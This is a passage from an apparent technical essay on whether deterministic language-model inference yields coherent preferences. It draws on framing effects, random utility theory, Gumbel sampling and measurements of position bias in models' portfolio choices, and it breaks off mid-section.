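| Lives lost (155 people) | 400 people die | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that all 600 do | 22% | 78% |

The two rows describe the same programs, because if 200 of the 600 people at risk live, the other 400 die. Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from some starting point, and that each additional life makes less difference than the one before. The first version starts from everyone dying, so saving 200 people feels more than a third as good as saving 600. The second starts from nobody dying, so losing 400 feels more than two-thirds as bad as losing 600.

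Each student saw only one version, so the table doesn't show any individual contradicting themselves. But the share choosing the certain program fell by 50 percentage points, and if the two groups were alike, at least half of the students would have chosen differently with the other wording. *Choices, Values, and Frames* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1984) reports that the effect persists when the same people answer both versions within a few minutes. People who noticed the conflict between their answers were typically puzzled. After rereading the problems, they still wanted the certain program in one version and the gamble in the other, and they also wanted to be consistent.

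Expertise doesn't seem to help much. Arrow describes a study by McNeil and colleagues in which physicians chose between surgery and radiation for cancer. When the data were presented as chances of survival, 84% preferred surgery, but only 50% did when the same data were presented as chances of dying.

A reversal can also cost money directly, without any dealer or series of trades. Tversky and Kahneman asked 150 people to make two choices at once. The first was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of winning $1,000. The second was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. The most popular combination, which 73% chose, was the sure gain with the risky loss. Only 3% chose the risky gain with the sure loss. Adding up the amounts gives:

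- the popular combination: a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760
- the unpopular combination: a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750

The unpopular combination is $10 better whatever happens. When Tversky and Kahneman gave the combined figures to another 86 people, all of them chose the better one. I think this is a better argument for description invariance than any money pump is for transitivity, because it requires no assumptions about what the chooser foresees.

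### Choice with frames

Salant and Rubinstein (2008), in *(A, f): Choice with Frames*, include the description in their choice rule $c(A, f)$, which picks one option from the set $A$ under the frame $f$. A frame can be anything a chooser can observe that affects her choice but is irrelevant to a rational assessment of the options, such as the order of a list, a default, a deadline or the number of advertisements for each option. So $f$ can stand for a whole presentation and not just its wording.

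An observer who sees the choices but not the frames can only collect the picks:

$$C_c(A) = \{x : c(A, f) = x \text{ for some frame } f\}$$

A chooser who always picks whichever portfolio comes first gives exactly one answer in each frame, but the collected set contains both portfolios. Description invariance holds only if the collected set has a single member for every $A$.

Salant and Rubinstein also ask when the collected choices look like the work of one preference ordering, with ties allowed. They give two conditions that are enough together. The first is that each frame brings one ranking into play, so that in frame $f$ the person always picks the option that ranks highest by that frame's ranking, whatever the set. The second links the frames:

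$$\text{if } c(A, f) = x,\; c(B, g) = y \text{ and } y \in A, \text{ then } c(A \cup B, h) = x \text{ for some frame } h.$$

The second condition reflects the idea that $x$ did at least as well as $y$, and $y$ did at least as well as everything else in $B$. If these choices follow a single ordering, $x$ should be among the best options in the two sets combined, and some frame should lead her to pick it. If a rule meets both conditions, its collected choices always fit a single complete and transitive ordering. Some rules that break the conditions also produce choices that fit such an ordering.

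Their example of a failure is a person who picks her favorite option in a good mood and her least favorite in a bad one. An investor who takes the lowest risk under one wording and the highest under another fails in the same way. Offered low and medium risk, she picks low under the first wording and medium under the second. Offered medium and high, she picks medium under the first and high under the second. Medium therefore appears to tie with both, but she never picks it when offered all three. No single ranking fits all these choices, although the choices under each wording fit one.

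Passing the test doesn't show much, however. The chooser who always takes the first option passes, because her collected set always contains every option, as it would if she were indifferent between them. A saver who goes down a list of accounts and takes the first that pays at least 4% also passes. If the accounts pay 5%, 6% and 2%, she will take either the 5% or the 6% account, depending on which comes first. Her collected choices fit an ordering in which those two accounts tie, but she may well prefer 6% to 5%. Salant and Rubinstein point out that someone who controlled the list and cared about her interests would put the better account first.

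### When choices vary by chance

Border imagines having a burrito on Monday, pasta on Tuesday and sushi on Wednesday, all from the same cafeteria. If each lunch is a separate choice from the same menu, this breaks the weak axiom, which seems harsh. Random utility theory, which Block and Marschak developed in a 1960 paper, allows for such variation. On each occasion the person has a complete ranking, but chance determines which one. The probability that she picks $x$ from $A$ is

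$$P(x, A) = \Pr\big(U(x) > U(y) \text{ for every other } y \in A\big)$$

where $U$ is the value she puts on an option on that occasion. The odds of each ranking have to be the same whichever set she faces.

For example, suppose a saver ranks stocks above bonds above cash 50% of the time, bonds above cash above stocks 30% of the time, and cash above bonds above stocks 20% of the time. She picks stocks 50% of the time, bonds 30% and cash 20% when all three are available. If cash is unavailable, she picks bonds whenever she would have picked cash, so she picks bonds 50% of the time.

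Nobody can predict her next choice, but the probabilities have to obey exact rules:

- Adding an option can never make an existing one more popular, because the newcomer can only take over occasions on which something else was best. This rule is known as regularity. The cameras break it, since B rose from 52% to 68% when C arrived.
- The probabilities of choosing cash over bonds, bonds over stocks and stocks over cash can add up to at most 2. No ranking contains all three preferences, so at most two of them hold on any occasion. If each had a probability of 0.7, the total would be 2.1, which is impossible.
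- If someone chooses bonds over cash 90% of the time and bonds over stocks 90% of the time, she must choose bonds from all three at least 80% of the time. Bonds lose to cash on 10% of occasions and to stocks on 10%, so they lose to something on at most 20%.

Block and Marschak derived a list of such inequalities for any number of options. In 1978 Jean-Claude Falmagne proved that any probabilities that satisfy all of them could have come from random rankings.

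The psychologist Duncan Luce had proposed a stricter rule in 1959. Each option has a fixed positive weight $v$, and

$$P(x, A) = \frac{v(x)}{\sum_{y \in A} v(y)}$$

Under Luce's rule, the ratio between the probabilities of two options stays the same whatever else is available. Economists often call this independence from irrelevant alternatives too, although it is a different condition from property α. Some sensible people violate it. Suppose a commuter drives half the time and takes a red bus half the time, and the bus company adds a blue bus that is otherwise identical. Luce's rule gives each of the three options a probability of one-third. We would expect her to keep driving half the time and split the rest between the buses, which random utility allows.

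In 1974 the economist Daniel McFadden derived Luce's formula from a random utility model, in which each option's utility is a fixed value plus independent random noise with a particular distribution. The softmax formula for turning logits into probabilities has the same form.

When a chooser's answers vary by chance, description invariance means that the probability of each choice stays the same however the options are described. A person who chooses lunch unpredictably can meet this standard, as long as the menu's wording doesn't change the odds. Responses to the disease problem violate this version as well, because chance variation within each group can't explain a fall from 72% to 22%.

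If every probability is 0 or 1, regularity becomes property α, which requires that an option chosen from a set also be chosen from every subset that contains it. Of the 24 deterministic choice functions for cash, bonds and stocks, 18 fail this test.

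## Why the step from determinism to coherence fails

A choice function assigns exactly one option to each set of options, and a deterministic model returns exactly one output for each prompt. The resemblance makes it tempting to treat a deterministic model as a coherent chooser. The argument for doing so has four steps:

1. A model that answers the same prompt differently on different runs has no settled choice.
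2. Deterministic inference removes this variation.
3. Under deterministic inference, therefore, the model has settled choices.
4. Settled choices are coherent preferences.

We reason about people in much the same way. If a friend always orders tea from the same menu, we readily say she prefers it to coffee, but we hesitate if she sometimes orders coffee instead. Many economists also define preference by choice, so a chooser whose choices never vary seems to have everything a preference requires.

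The argument fails between its last two steps because the word "choice" changes meaning. Deterministic inference fixes one output for each prompt, but many prompts can describe the same decision problem, and coherence requires the same choice for all of them. The earlier steps also need some qualification, but even if they were repaired, the conclusion still would not follow.

### Variation between runs

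A model's answers can vary while its probabilities stay fixed, and random utility theory counts some choosers of this kind as coherent. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, looked for this pattern in seven open models. They asked each model many times to compare pairs of items, such as which of two jokes was funnier or which of two people a runaway car should hit, using four wordings and both orders for every pair.

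Chawla and colleagues rejected the usual explanation for inconsistent answers, that a model has one ranking with random noise around it, for nearly every combination of model and task. For example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favored sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. Such cycles remained when they analyzed each wording and order separately. A mixture of several rankings, with the model following one each time, often predicted new answers better than a single ranking did. The effective number of rankings ranged from one to about five. A model that follows such a mixture gives different answers on different runs, but it may still be coherent as a random chooser.

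Deterministic inference removes the variation if the operator keeps the setup fixed and the deterministic mode works for that model. However, a few repeated runs can't confirm that the variation is gone. Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, considers a system that gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time. Three runs will all agree 73% of the time, and eight runs will all agree 43% of the time.

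In a working deterministic mode, a model always gives the same output for the same prompt. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), which opposes deterministic inference, objects that this output is a single fragile path through the model's probabilities and shouldn't be mistaken for the model itself. The objection has some force, because greedy decoding makes an answer with 54% probability look as certain as one with 99%. But even if we accept the single path as the model's real answer, determinism only fixes the answer to each prompt and doesn't ensure that the answers to different prompts are coherent with each other.

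### Four kinds of chooser

We can show that determinism and coherence are independent by finding an example of each combination. A deterministic chooser is coherent here if its choices fit a single ranking and don't depend on how the options are presented. A random chooser is coherent if its choice probabilities don't depend on how the options are presented and could come from drawing a ranking at random with fixed odds.

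Suppose a program receives a question in ordinary English that offers two of three drinks: tea, coffee and juice.

| | Coherent | Incoherent |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | Picks whichever drink comes higher in the ranking tea, coffee, juice | Picks by a hash of the prompt, or follows a table in which tea beats coffee, coffee beats juice and juice beats tea |
| Random | Draws one of several rankings with fixed odds, then picks whichever drink comes higher in it | Picks the drink that the prompt mentions first 90% of the time |

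The random and incoherent program picks tea over coffee 90% of the time if the prompt mentions tea first, and 10% of the time if it mentions coffee first. Its odds depend on the order, so it violates description invariance.

A hash function is a calculation that turns any text into a number. A very simple one adds up the numeric codes that computers use for characters. To choose between tea and coffee, a program can divide the total by two and pick tea if the remainder is 0 or coffee if it is 1. The codes in "Tea or coffee?" add up to 1,250, so the program picks tea. Without the question mark they add up to 1,187, and it picks coffee.

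This program is more reliably deterministic than any language-model server. It adds whole numbers, so it never rounds, and it gives the same answer on any computer, however busy. But deleting a question mark reverses its choice. With a stronger hash function, such as SHA-256, each new wording would act like a new coin toss. About half of all rewordings would change the answer, and the chance that ten wordings all led to the same drink would be 1 in 512. No preference between tea and coffee fits these choices unless the wording counts as part of the options, and in that case every deterministic map from prompts to choices has a utility function that fits it.

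A program that follows the circular table looks up the two drinks on offer and ignores everything else in the prompt, so rewording or reordering the prompt does not change its choice. It satisfies description invariance, but a dealer could charge it for a series of swaps that ends with the drink it started with. One settled choice per decision problem is therefore not enough for coherent preferences, because the choices must also be consistent with one another across problems.

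Removing randomness can even create a circular table. Suppose a model follows each of these rankings a third of the time:

- tea, coffee, juice
- coffee, juice, tea
- juice, tea, coffee

Suppose a model answers each question by drawing one of three equally likely rankings, listed from best to worst: tea, coffee, juice; coffee, juice, tea; or juice, tea, coffee. It then picks tea over coffee, coffee over juice, and juice over tea, each with probability 2/3. With sampling, these choices are random but coherent, because they come from rankings with fixed odds. Greedy decoding always returns the more probable answer, so if the model answers in a single token, it will pick tea over coffee, coffee over juice, and juice over tea every time. Majority votes can form a cycle for the same reason, even when every voter has a consistent ranking. Chawla and colleagues trace this observation back to Ramon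 Llull's work on church elections in the thirteenth century.

### How many deterministic choosers are transitive

With $n$ options there are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs. A deterministic chooser that ignores how the options are presented always picks the same option from a given pair. Either option could be that pick, so there are $2^{n(n-1)/2}$ possible tables of answers.

If a table is transitive, one option beats all the others, another beats all the rest, and so on down to the last. Each transitive table therefore matches one ranking, and there are $n!$ rankings (that is, $n \times (n-1) \times \dots \times 1$). The share of tables that are transitive is

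$$\frac{n!}{2^{n(n-1)/2}}$$

| Options | Pairs | Possible tables | Transitive tables | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 8 | 6 | 75% |
| 4 | 6 | 64 | 24 | 37.5% |
| 5 | 10 | 1,024 | 120 | 11.7% |
| 10 | 45 | about 35 trillion | 3,628,800 | about 1 in 10 million |

With three drinks, the two tables that fail are those in which the preferences form a cycle, one in each direction. The share of coherent tables falls quickly as options are added, because each new option forms a pair with every existing one, and all of these pairs have to be consistent with the rest.

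These figures overstate the share of coherent tables because they leave out any effect of how the prompt presents each pair. If the chooser's answer can also depend on which option comes first, each pair has two answers, one for each order. With three options, there are then 64 possible deterministic tables instead of 8, and still only 6 are coherent. With five options, there are 1,048,576, of which 120 are coherent, or about 1 in 8,700. The share would be lower still if answers also depended on the prompt's wording.

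The counts show which patterns of answers determinism permits, but not how often trained models produce them. If training set each answer by a coin toss, a quarter of all sets of three options would form a circle, since two of the eight possible tables do. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports much lower rates for language models judging long written answers: 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5.

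Trained models are also far less sensitive to wording than a hash. *SecJev* (2026) describes a family of models in four sizes, trained to make computer-security decisions. When the developers reworded 1,400 questions, the models kept between 95% and 98% of their answers, depending on size, whereas a strong hash would keep half at best. Still, between 15 and 38 of the rewordings turned a correct answer into a wrong one.

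A model can therefore be deterministic and close to coherent, but the coherence has to come from what it learned. Determinism alone doesn't rule out any of the tables in the count.

### Invariance to the batch and to the presentation

The two requirements look similar as formulas. In a shortened version of Xin and colleagues' notation, let $F(x; B)$ be the model's output for prompt $x$ when the server's batch is in state $B$, with everything else fixed. Let $o(x, y)$ be the option that output $y$ refers to in prompt $x$.

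$$\text{Invariance to the batch:} \quad F(x; B) = F(x; B')$$

$$\text{Invariance to the presentation:} \quad o(x, F(x; B)) = o(x', F(x'; B))$$

Here $B'$ is any other batch state, and $x'$ is any other prompt that describes the same decision problem as $x$.

The function $o$ is necessary because a model that answers "A" to both versions of the portfolio question gives identical outputs but picks different portfolios.

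Engineers can test batch invariance just by comparing two outputs bit by bit, without understanding the prompt. To test presentation invariance, someone has to judge which prompts describe the same problem. That judgment depends on what the prompts mean, so changing the order in which a server adds numbers can't settle it.

Invariance to the batch and invariance to the presentation do not imply each other. The hash program has the first but not the second. A model might favor tea so strongly that it picks tea under every wording, even though rounding errors on a busy server change the sentences around its answer.

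Tests of real agents also suggest that a model can be consistent across repeated runs without being robust to rewording. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on customer-service and general-assistant tasks. They measured consistency by running each task five times with the same instructions, at temperature zero where the model allowed it. They measured robustness by writing five paraphrases of each task and comparing the success rate on these with the rate on the original. Larger models were generally more robust, but smaller models were often at least as consistent. *ReliabilityBench* (2026), another set of agent tests, also measures consistency and robustness to rewording separately.

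Neither of Rabanser and colleagues' scores directly tests coherence. An agent that fails a task five times out of five gets a perfect consistency score on that task. The robustness score compares averages, so reversals in opposite directions can cancel out. If a paraphrase made an agent fail ten tasks it used to solve and solve ten it used to fail, its success rate would stay the same and its robustness score would be perfect. This happened on a smaller scale in the security tests, where reordering the options changed the accuracy of the *SecJev* models by less than one percentage point but changed between 1.2% and 2.6% of their individual answers.

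### Agents seldom receive the same prompt twice

An agent that acts over many steps depends on much more than the model. Hydari and Iqbal represent each round of its work as

$$S_r \to Y_r \to A_r \to O_r \to S_{r+1}$$

In their example of a refund dispute, the state $S_r$ contains the customer's goal, the conversation so far, the refund policy, the available tools, the current time, and the current condition of the order database and the support queue. Software builds the prompt from this state. The model then produces the output $Y_r$, which leads to an action $A_r$, such as looking up the order, and the database returns $O_r$.

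Deterministic inference covers only the step from the prompt to $Y_r$. As Hydari and Iqbal point out, a seed can't stop a database row or a web page from changing, or a tool from timing out.

Agent prompts are also long. *Bursts That Outlast Themselves* (2026), a study of servers for agents, reports a prompt length of 21,600 tokens midway through a session. Two such prompts are identical only if every token matches, and agents often insert text that never repeats.

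Evidence of this comes from work on prompt caching, which lets a provider reuse earlier computation when a new prompt begins exactly like an old one. In *Silent and Costly*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) examined 120 caching bugs in ten popular open-source agents. In 13, the software put a value that changed with every request, such as a timestamp or random ID, into the part of the prompt that was supposed to stay the same. In another 15, it rebuilt that part in a different order for each call, and in 10 it wrote identical content in different ways. Most of the 120 bugs produced no error message and showed up only as higher costs and slower responses.

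PrivateGPT, a program for asking questions about private documents, began its instructions with the current time down to a fraction of a second, which prevented them from being cached across requests. Its developer fixed this by giving only the date, so the instructions now stay the same for a day. In two other agents, goose and nanobot, developers instead moved the time out of the cached part of the prompt. This also fixes the caching, but the prompt as a whole still changes if it includes the time elsewhere.

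Similar requests come up far more often than identical ones. *SemanticALLI* (2026), which describes a caching system for agents, reports a test with 500 prompts. None exactly matched an earlier prompt, but 194 were close to one by an automatic measure of similarity. Prompts that are close by this measure may not pose the same decision problem, but even when they do, deterministic inference doesn't ensure that the agent makes the same choice.

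A small difference in the text can have large effects later. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on 500 software problems. In two runs at temperature zero, Qwen3-32B had to change how Django, a web framework, handles pages of results. It wrote the same 93 tokens both times. Then in one run it proposed to search for a particular piece of code, and in the other to check the source code. The first wording led to a search of a single file and a patch that broke the program, while the second led to a search of the whole directory and a working solution.

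Rounding on the server probably caused that split, and a working deterministic mode would have prevented it. But no deterministic mode can stop a new timestamp or search result from changing the text. Some changes matter less. Rabanser and colleagues found that most models handled renamed fields and changed date formats in a tool's output well. Some models had more difficulty with paraphrased instructions.

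For an agent, it can also be unclear what counts as making the same choice. Khatchadourian ran Claude Sonnet 4 three times on each of 50 invented data problems. The model reached the same final decision all three times on 84% of the problems, but used the same sequence of tools on only 26%. For a financial record with a negative trade price, all three runs ended with a decision to quarantine the record, but only one called the tool that escalates a case to a person. These runs used the provider's default sampling, so they don't test deterministic inference. The 84% may also be too high, because the software recorded "quarantine" whenever it couldn't find a decision in the model's answer.

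The same actions can have different effects on an agent's environment. In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) reran the agent's unchanged code from 71 failed runs in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. The printed output, database changes and test results all matched in 42 cases under the recorded settings. Resetting the random-number generator before each interaction raised this to 68. In one comparison, the same call to an app returned the same response but changed the database differently, so an agent would have had no immediate sign of the difference.

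Engineers can get around much of this by recording a run and playing it back. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes a system that stores each of the model's responses under a hash of the entire request, including the instructions, messages and tool definitions. If the agent later sends an identical request, the system returns the stored response, so the model doesn't need to be deterministic. In strict mode, the replay fails if a step reads the clock. Hydari and Iqbal recommend controlled reruns like these to find out why an agent behaved as it did. Such reruns help a company investigate last week's refund decision, but a new customer's request has no stored response to return.

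## How fixed seeds and greedy decoding produce reversals

Sampling with a fixed seed and greedy decoding are both deterministic, but both can produce reversals. With a fixed seed, two versions of a question can receive different random noise, and the resulting disagreement then repeats on every run. Greedy decoding uses no noise, but a small bias toward one position can determine the answer every time.

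### Sampling as a contest between noisy scores

Sampling can work with a single random number, but serving software often uses another method with the same odds. It draws a separate random number $r_i$ between 0 and 1 for every token in the vocabulary and converts it into noise:

$$g_i = -\ln(-\ln r_i)$$

The software multiplies each token's Gumbel noise, $g_i$, by the temperature, $T$, adds the result to the token's logit, $z_i$, and picks the token with the highest total, $z_i + T g_i$. At a temperature of zero, the noise term disappears, which leaves greedy decoding.

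Suppose the temperature is 1 and the logits are 0.4 for "A" and 0 for "B". If the random numbers are 0.30 for "A" and 0.70 for "B", the noise is -0.19 for "A" and 1.03 for "B". The totals are 0.21 and 1.03, so the software picks "B" although "A" has the higher logit. If we swap the two random numbers, the totals are 1.43 and -0.19, and the software picks "A".

Buchanan and Foster prove that this contest gives exactly the softmax probabilities. Suppose token $i$ has drawn noise $\varepsilon$. It beats token $j$ if

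$$g_j < \frac{z_i - z_j}{T} + \varepsilon$$

Gumbel noise falls below any value $v$ with probability $\exp(-e^{-v})$. The draws are independent, so the chance that $i$ beats every rival is the product of these probabilities. Averaging the product over all values of $\varepsilon$, with $t = e^{-\varepsilon}$, gives

$$P(i) = \int_0^\infty e^{-Kt}\,dt = \frac{1}{K}, \qquad K = \sum_j e^{(z_j - z_i)/T}$$

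and $1/K$ is the softmax formula with its top and bottom divided by $e^{z_i/T}$. With only two options, the probability of "A" is $1/(1 + e^{-\text{gap}/T})$.

In the proof, a sampled answer is a choice in McFadden's random utility model. The logit is the fixed part of an option's utility, and the temperature sets the size of the random part. Economists have to infer the fixed part from people's choices, but Buchanan and Foster could read it directly from models with published weights.

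Because the equivalence holds exactly for any logits, it is only limited evidence of coherence. It applies to one prompt at a time. If rewording the prompt changes a portfolio's utility relative to its rival, the choices under each wording still fit a random utility model perfectly, but no single set of utilities explains the choices across all wordings. Buchanan and Foster therefore treat consistency across prompts as something to test.

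### What the noise depends on

A seed fixes the noise, but whether two prompts with the same seed get the same noise depends on the software.

In vLLM's standard sampling code, each request with a seed has its own random-number generator, which supplies new noise for the whole vocabulary at every step. (The code draws the noise in a different but equivalent form.) The draws don't depend on the prompt, so two paraphrases with the same seed should get the same noise at each token position in their answers.

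vLLM's *Model Runner V2 Design Document* describes a rewrite that computes the noise directly from the seed, without keeping a generator for each request. In the reference code for this version, vLLM calculates each token's noise from the seed, the position in the text and the token's number in the vocabulary. Positions in a language model normally count from the start of the prompt. If they do here, a paraphrase that is one token longer gets entirely different noise, while a prompt that lists the same options in the other order usually has the same length and gets the same noise.

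SGLang also adds Gumbel noise, which LMSYS says comes from a hash of the seed. According to SGLang's documentation page *Deterministic Inference*, deterministic mode uses a seed of 42 for every request that doesn't set its own. The page guarantees the same response for the same prompt and seed, but it doesn't specify whether the noise also depends on position, so readers can't tell from it whether two paraphrases would get the same noise.

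The noise can also depend on other people's requests. In FlashInfer, a library of GPU kernels that includes sampling functions, a request's row in the batch affects its random numbers, even when the seed is the same. vLLM avoids this by switching to its own code for requests with seeds.

### Ten paraphrases and one seed

Suppose someone writes ten paraphrases of a question, and the model's logit gap is 0.4 in favor of "A" for every one of them. The options keep their letters throughout. At a temperature of 1, the probability of "A" is

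$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-0.4}} \approx 0.599$$

in each paraphrase. By the standard for random choosers, this model satisfies description invariance perfectly, because the wording doesn't affect its odds.

Now fix the seed, and suppose that each paraphrase gets its own noise, as it would in the newer vLLM code if all ten had different lengths. Any two paraphrases disagree if one yields "A" and the other "B", which has a probability of 2 × 0.599 × 0.401, or 0.48. All ten agree with a probability of

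$$0.599^{10} + 0.401^{10} \approx 0.006$$

These figures are the same as for ordinary sampling with no seed, but a fixed seed can turn variation between runs into variation between prompts. Without a seed, each paraphrase yields "A" about 60% of the time, so anyone who sends the same prompt repeatedly will see the answer vary. With the seed, perhaps six of the paraphrases yield "A" and the other four yield "B" on every run.

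A tester who only repeated identical prompts would find this model perfectly consistent, while one who compared paraphrases would find stable reversals that look like sensitivity to phrasing. Both impressions would be wrong, because the model's logit gap is the same for every wording. Trying several seeds would show that the seed causes the reversals, since each one would divide the paraphrases differently.

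Greedy decoding picks "A" for all ten paraphrases because "A" has the higher logit in each. Sampling with shared noise also gives ten matching answers, because the logits and the noise are the same for every paraphrase. That answer is "A" for about 60% of seeds and "B" for the rest.

Real paraphrases rarely have identical gaps, but shared noise still reduces disagreement between them. Suppose one wording has a gap of 0.4 and another a gap of 0.6, giving probabilities of "A" of 0.599 and 0.646. With separate noise, the two wordings disagree 47% of the time. With shared noise, they disagree only when the noise outweighs the smaller gap but not the larger one, which happens for about 5% of seeds, the difference between the two probabilities.

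### Shared noise and reordered options

Shared noise has the opposite effect when the options swap positions, because the software attaches the noise to the letters, not the options they stand for. Suppose a model prefers the safer of two portfolios by 0.4 and has no bias toward either position. The safer portfolio's letter then leads by 0.4, whether the portfolio is listed first as "A" or second as "B".

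Let $d$ be the noise for "A" minus the noise for "B", which is the same in both prompts. If $d$ is above 0.4, the model answers "A" to both prompts, and if $d$ is below -0.4, it answers "B" to both. In either case it picks a different portfolio in each prompt. Each case has a probability of 0.401, so the choice reverses for 80% of seeds. With separate noise for each prompt, it would reverse 48% of the time, and with greedy decoding it would never reverse.

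In the example with random numbers of 0.30 and 0.70, the noise favored "B" by 1.22. If an operator kept that seed, a model with no position bias would reverse its choice on exactly those pairs of portfolios whose logits differed by less than 1.22. It would behave just like a greedy model with a built-in preference for the second option. About half of all seeds favor one letter by more than 1.1.

This matters most when a whole service runs on one seed, as SGLang's deterministic mode does by default. If the noise doesn't depend on the prompt, every question answered with a single letter gets the same push toward one letter. If the noise depends on position, questions of the same length get the same push.

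Shared noise matters less when a model writes out its reasoning first. The model produces slightly different logits for two paraphrases, so at some point in a long response it will probably choose different tokens even with the same noise. The texts then diverge, and the final answers may come at different positions, where the noise differs. For long responses, a fixed seed probably works much as if each paraphrase had its own noise.

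### Content gap and position premium

Greedy decoding avoids all of these effects, but it is sensitive to a bias in the logits themselves. For any two options, we can split the logit gap into two parts. The content gap $c$ is the part that follows an option wherever it appears, and the position premium $p$ is the part that stays with the first place and its label. If $c$ is the advantage of the safer portfolio, the gap between "A" and "B" is

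$$\text{safer first: } G_1 = p + c \qquad\qquad \text{riskier first: } G_2 = p - c$$

Two measurements are enough to find both parts:

$$p = \frac{G_1 + G_2}{2} \qquad\qquad c = \frac{G_1 - G_2}{2}$$

Buchanan and Foster's fitted equation for Ministral 3 predicts gaps of 0.165 and 0.603 for the portfolios with returns of 5% and 12%. The premium is therefore 0.384 and the content gap is -0.219. The negative content gap means that Ministral 3 favors the riskier portfolio on content, but its preference for whichever portfolio comes first is stronger.

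Greedy decoding picks "A" whenever the gap is positive. It picks "A" in both orders if $p$ is greater than the size of $c$, and "B" in both if $p$ is negative and larger in size than $c$. In either case the model has chosen a different portfolio each time. If the content gap is the larger of the two, it determines the sign of both gaps, and the model chooses the same portfolio in both orders. So, leaving aside exact ties, reordering reverses a greedy choice exactly when

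$$|p| > |c|$$

Sampling blurs this boundary. Take a premium of 2 and a content gap of 1.8. The gaps are 3.8 in one order and 0.2 in the other, so at a temperature of 1 the probabilities of "A" are 0.978 and 0.550. With separate noise, the model gives the same letter both times, and so reverses its choice, with a probability of

$$0.978 \times 0.550 + 0.022 \times 0.450 \approx 0.55$$

With a content gap of 4.2 instead, the gaps are 6.2 and -2.2, and the probability of a reversal is about 0.10. Lowering the temperature moves these two probabilities in opposite directions:

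| Temperature | Reversals with a content gap of 1.8 | Reversals with a content gap of 4.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 52% | 27% |
| 1 | 55% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 1% |
| 0.1 | 88% | 0% |
| Greedy decoding | 100% | 0% |

Greedy decoding removes the occasional reversals in pairs where the options' content affects the model's choice more than their position does, and makes reversals certain in pairs where position has the larger effect. Whether it produces more or fewer reversals than sampling depends on how many of the model's decisions are of each kind.

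The disagreement in the first column also has different causes at different temperatures. At a temperature of 1, sending the prompt with a gap of 0.2 twice would produce different answers about half the time, so much of the 55% is ordinary sampling variation. Under greedy decoding, all of the disagreement comes from the order.

### Measuring the premium in real models

Buchanan and Foster's twelve models were all available in June 2026 and can answer without reasoning first. Seven have published weights, and the other five are commercial models: GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini from OpenAI, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 from Anthropic, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite from Google.

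The portfolios had expected returns of 2% to 18% and standard deviations of 10% to 55%, which gave 170 combinations. Each prompt ended with "I choose Option" so that the next token would be a letter. For the seven open models, one pass through the network gave the exact logits. For the commercial models, Buchanan and Foster mostly estimated the probabilities by sending each prompt 20 to 50 times at a temperature of 1.

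They gave the models each pair of portfolios in both orders. Half the difference between the two gaps is the content gap, and Buchanan and Foster fitted it to a simple utility function:

$$V = \mu - \beta(\sigma^2 + \mu^2)$$

Here $\mu$ is the expected return in percent, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation, $\beta$ measures the dislike of risk, and $\kappa$ converts differences in $V$ into logits. For Ministral 3, $\beta$ is 0.0114 and $\kappa$ is 0.098. $V$ is 3.58 for the portfolio with a 5% return and a 10% standard deviation, and 5.82 for the one with a 12% return and a 20% standard deviation. Multiplying the difference of 2.24 by $\kappa$ gives the content gap of 0.219.

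All twelve models were risk-averse, with $\beta$ between about 0.003 and 0.011. The equation explained 89% to 98% of the variation in the open models' content gaps, so these models respond systematically to return and risk.

To see when position decides the choice, Buchanan and Foster sorted pairs of portfolios into three types. In the first, one portfolio dominates the other, with a higher return and lower risk. In the second, the portfolio with the higher return is also riskier. In the third, the two portfolios have about equal value under the model's own fitted utility. They gave each open model 180 pairs of each type in both orders. The size of the content gap averaged 6.1 for the first type, 4.2 for the second and 1.8 for the third.

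Position decided none of the 1,260 choices in which one portfolio dominated, 14% of trade-offs, and 42% of choices near indifference. The inequality between premium and content gap predicts this pattern.

| Model | Average premium, in logits | Average premium, in points of $V$ | Trade-offs decided by position | Near-indifferent choices decided by position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.17 | 4.5 | 14% | 38% |
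| Ministral 3 8B | 0.38 | 3.9 | 9% | 43% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.59 | 3.6 | 15% | 59% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.72 | 2.9 | 18% | 27% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 1.38 | 2.2 | 16% | 39% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.30 | 1.0 | 20% | 53% |
| Gemma 4 31B | -0.57 | -0.4 | 4% | 36% |

The third column divides the premium by $\kappa$ to express it roughly in percentage points of return. For Ministral 3, listing an option first has about the same effect as adding almost four points to its return. A premium in logits means little by itself, because models differ so much in how strongly they respond to content. Gemma 4's premium favors the second option and is larger in logits than Ministral 3's, but a point of value moves Gemma 4's logits 15 times as much, which is probably why it had the fewest reversals on trade-offs.

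The average premium is still a poor predictor of how often a particular model reverses its choice. Qwen 3 8B has a small average premium but the most reversals on trade-offs. One reason is that the premium varies with the portfolios. Buchanan and Foster estimated it from a set of pairs chosen for statistical efficiency, then again from ten random sets. For Qwen 3 8B, the premium went from 0.30 in favor of the first option to an average of 0.99 in favor of the second. For both Llama models, Gemma 2 and Ministral 3, the two kinds of set gave similar results.

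The gap therefore splits exactly into two parts for any one pair of prompts, but nobody can measure the premium once and subtract it from every later decision. Buchanan and Foster found no meaningful difference when they replaced "A" and "B" with randomly chosen labels, which suggests that most of the premium comes from the order rather than the letters.

The 14% and 42% figures cover only the open models. The commercial models also strongly favored one position when both portfolios were identical, so position affects their choices too. It is unknown how often position outweighs content when the portfolios differ.

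### Cycles and irrelevant options

Buchanan and Foster also scored the models on several requirements of rational choice, from 0 to 1. All twelve had a perfect score for preferring a portfolio that was better in both respects. They differed more on three other tests:

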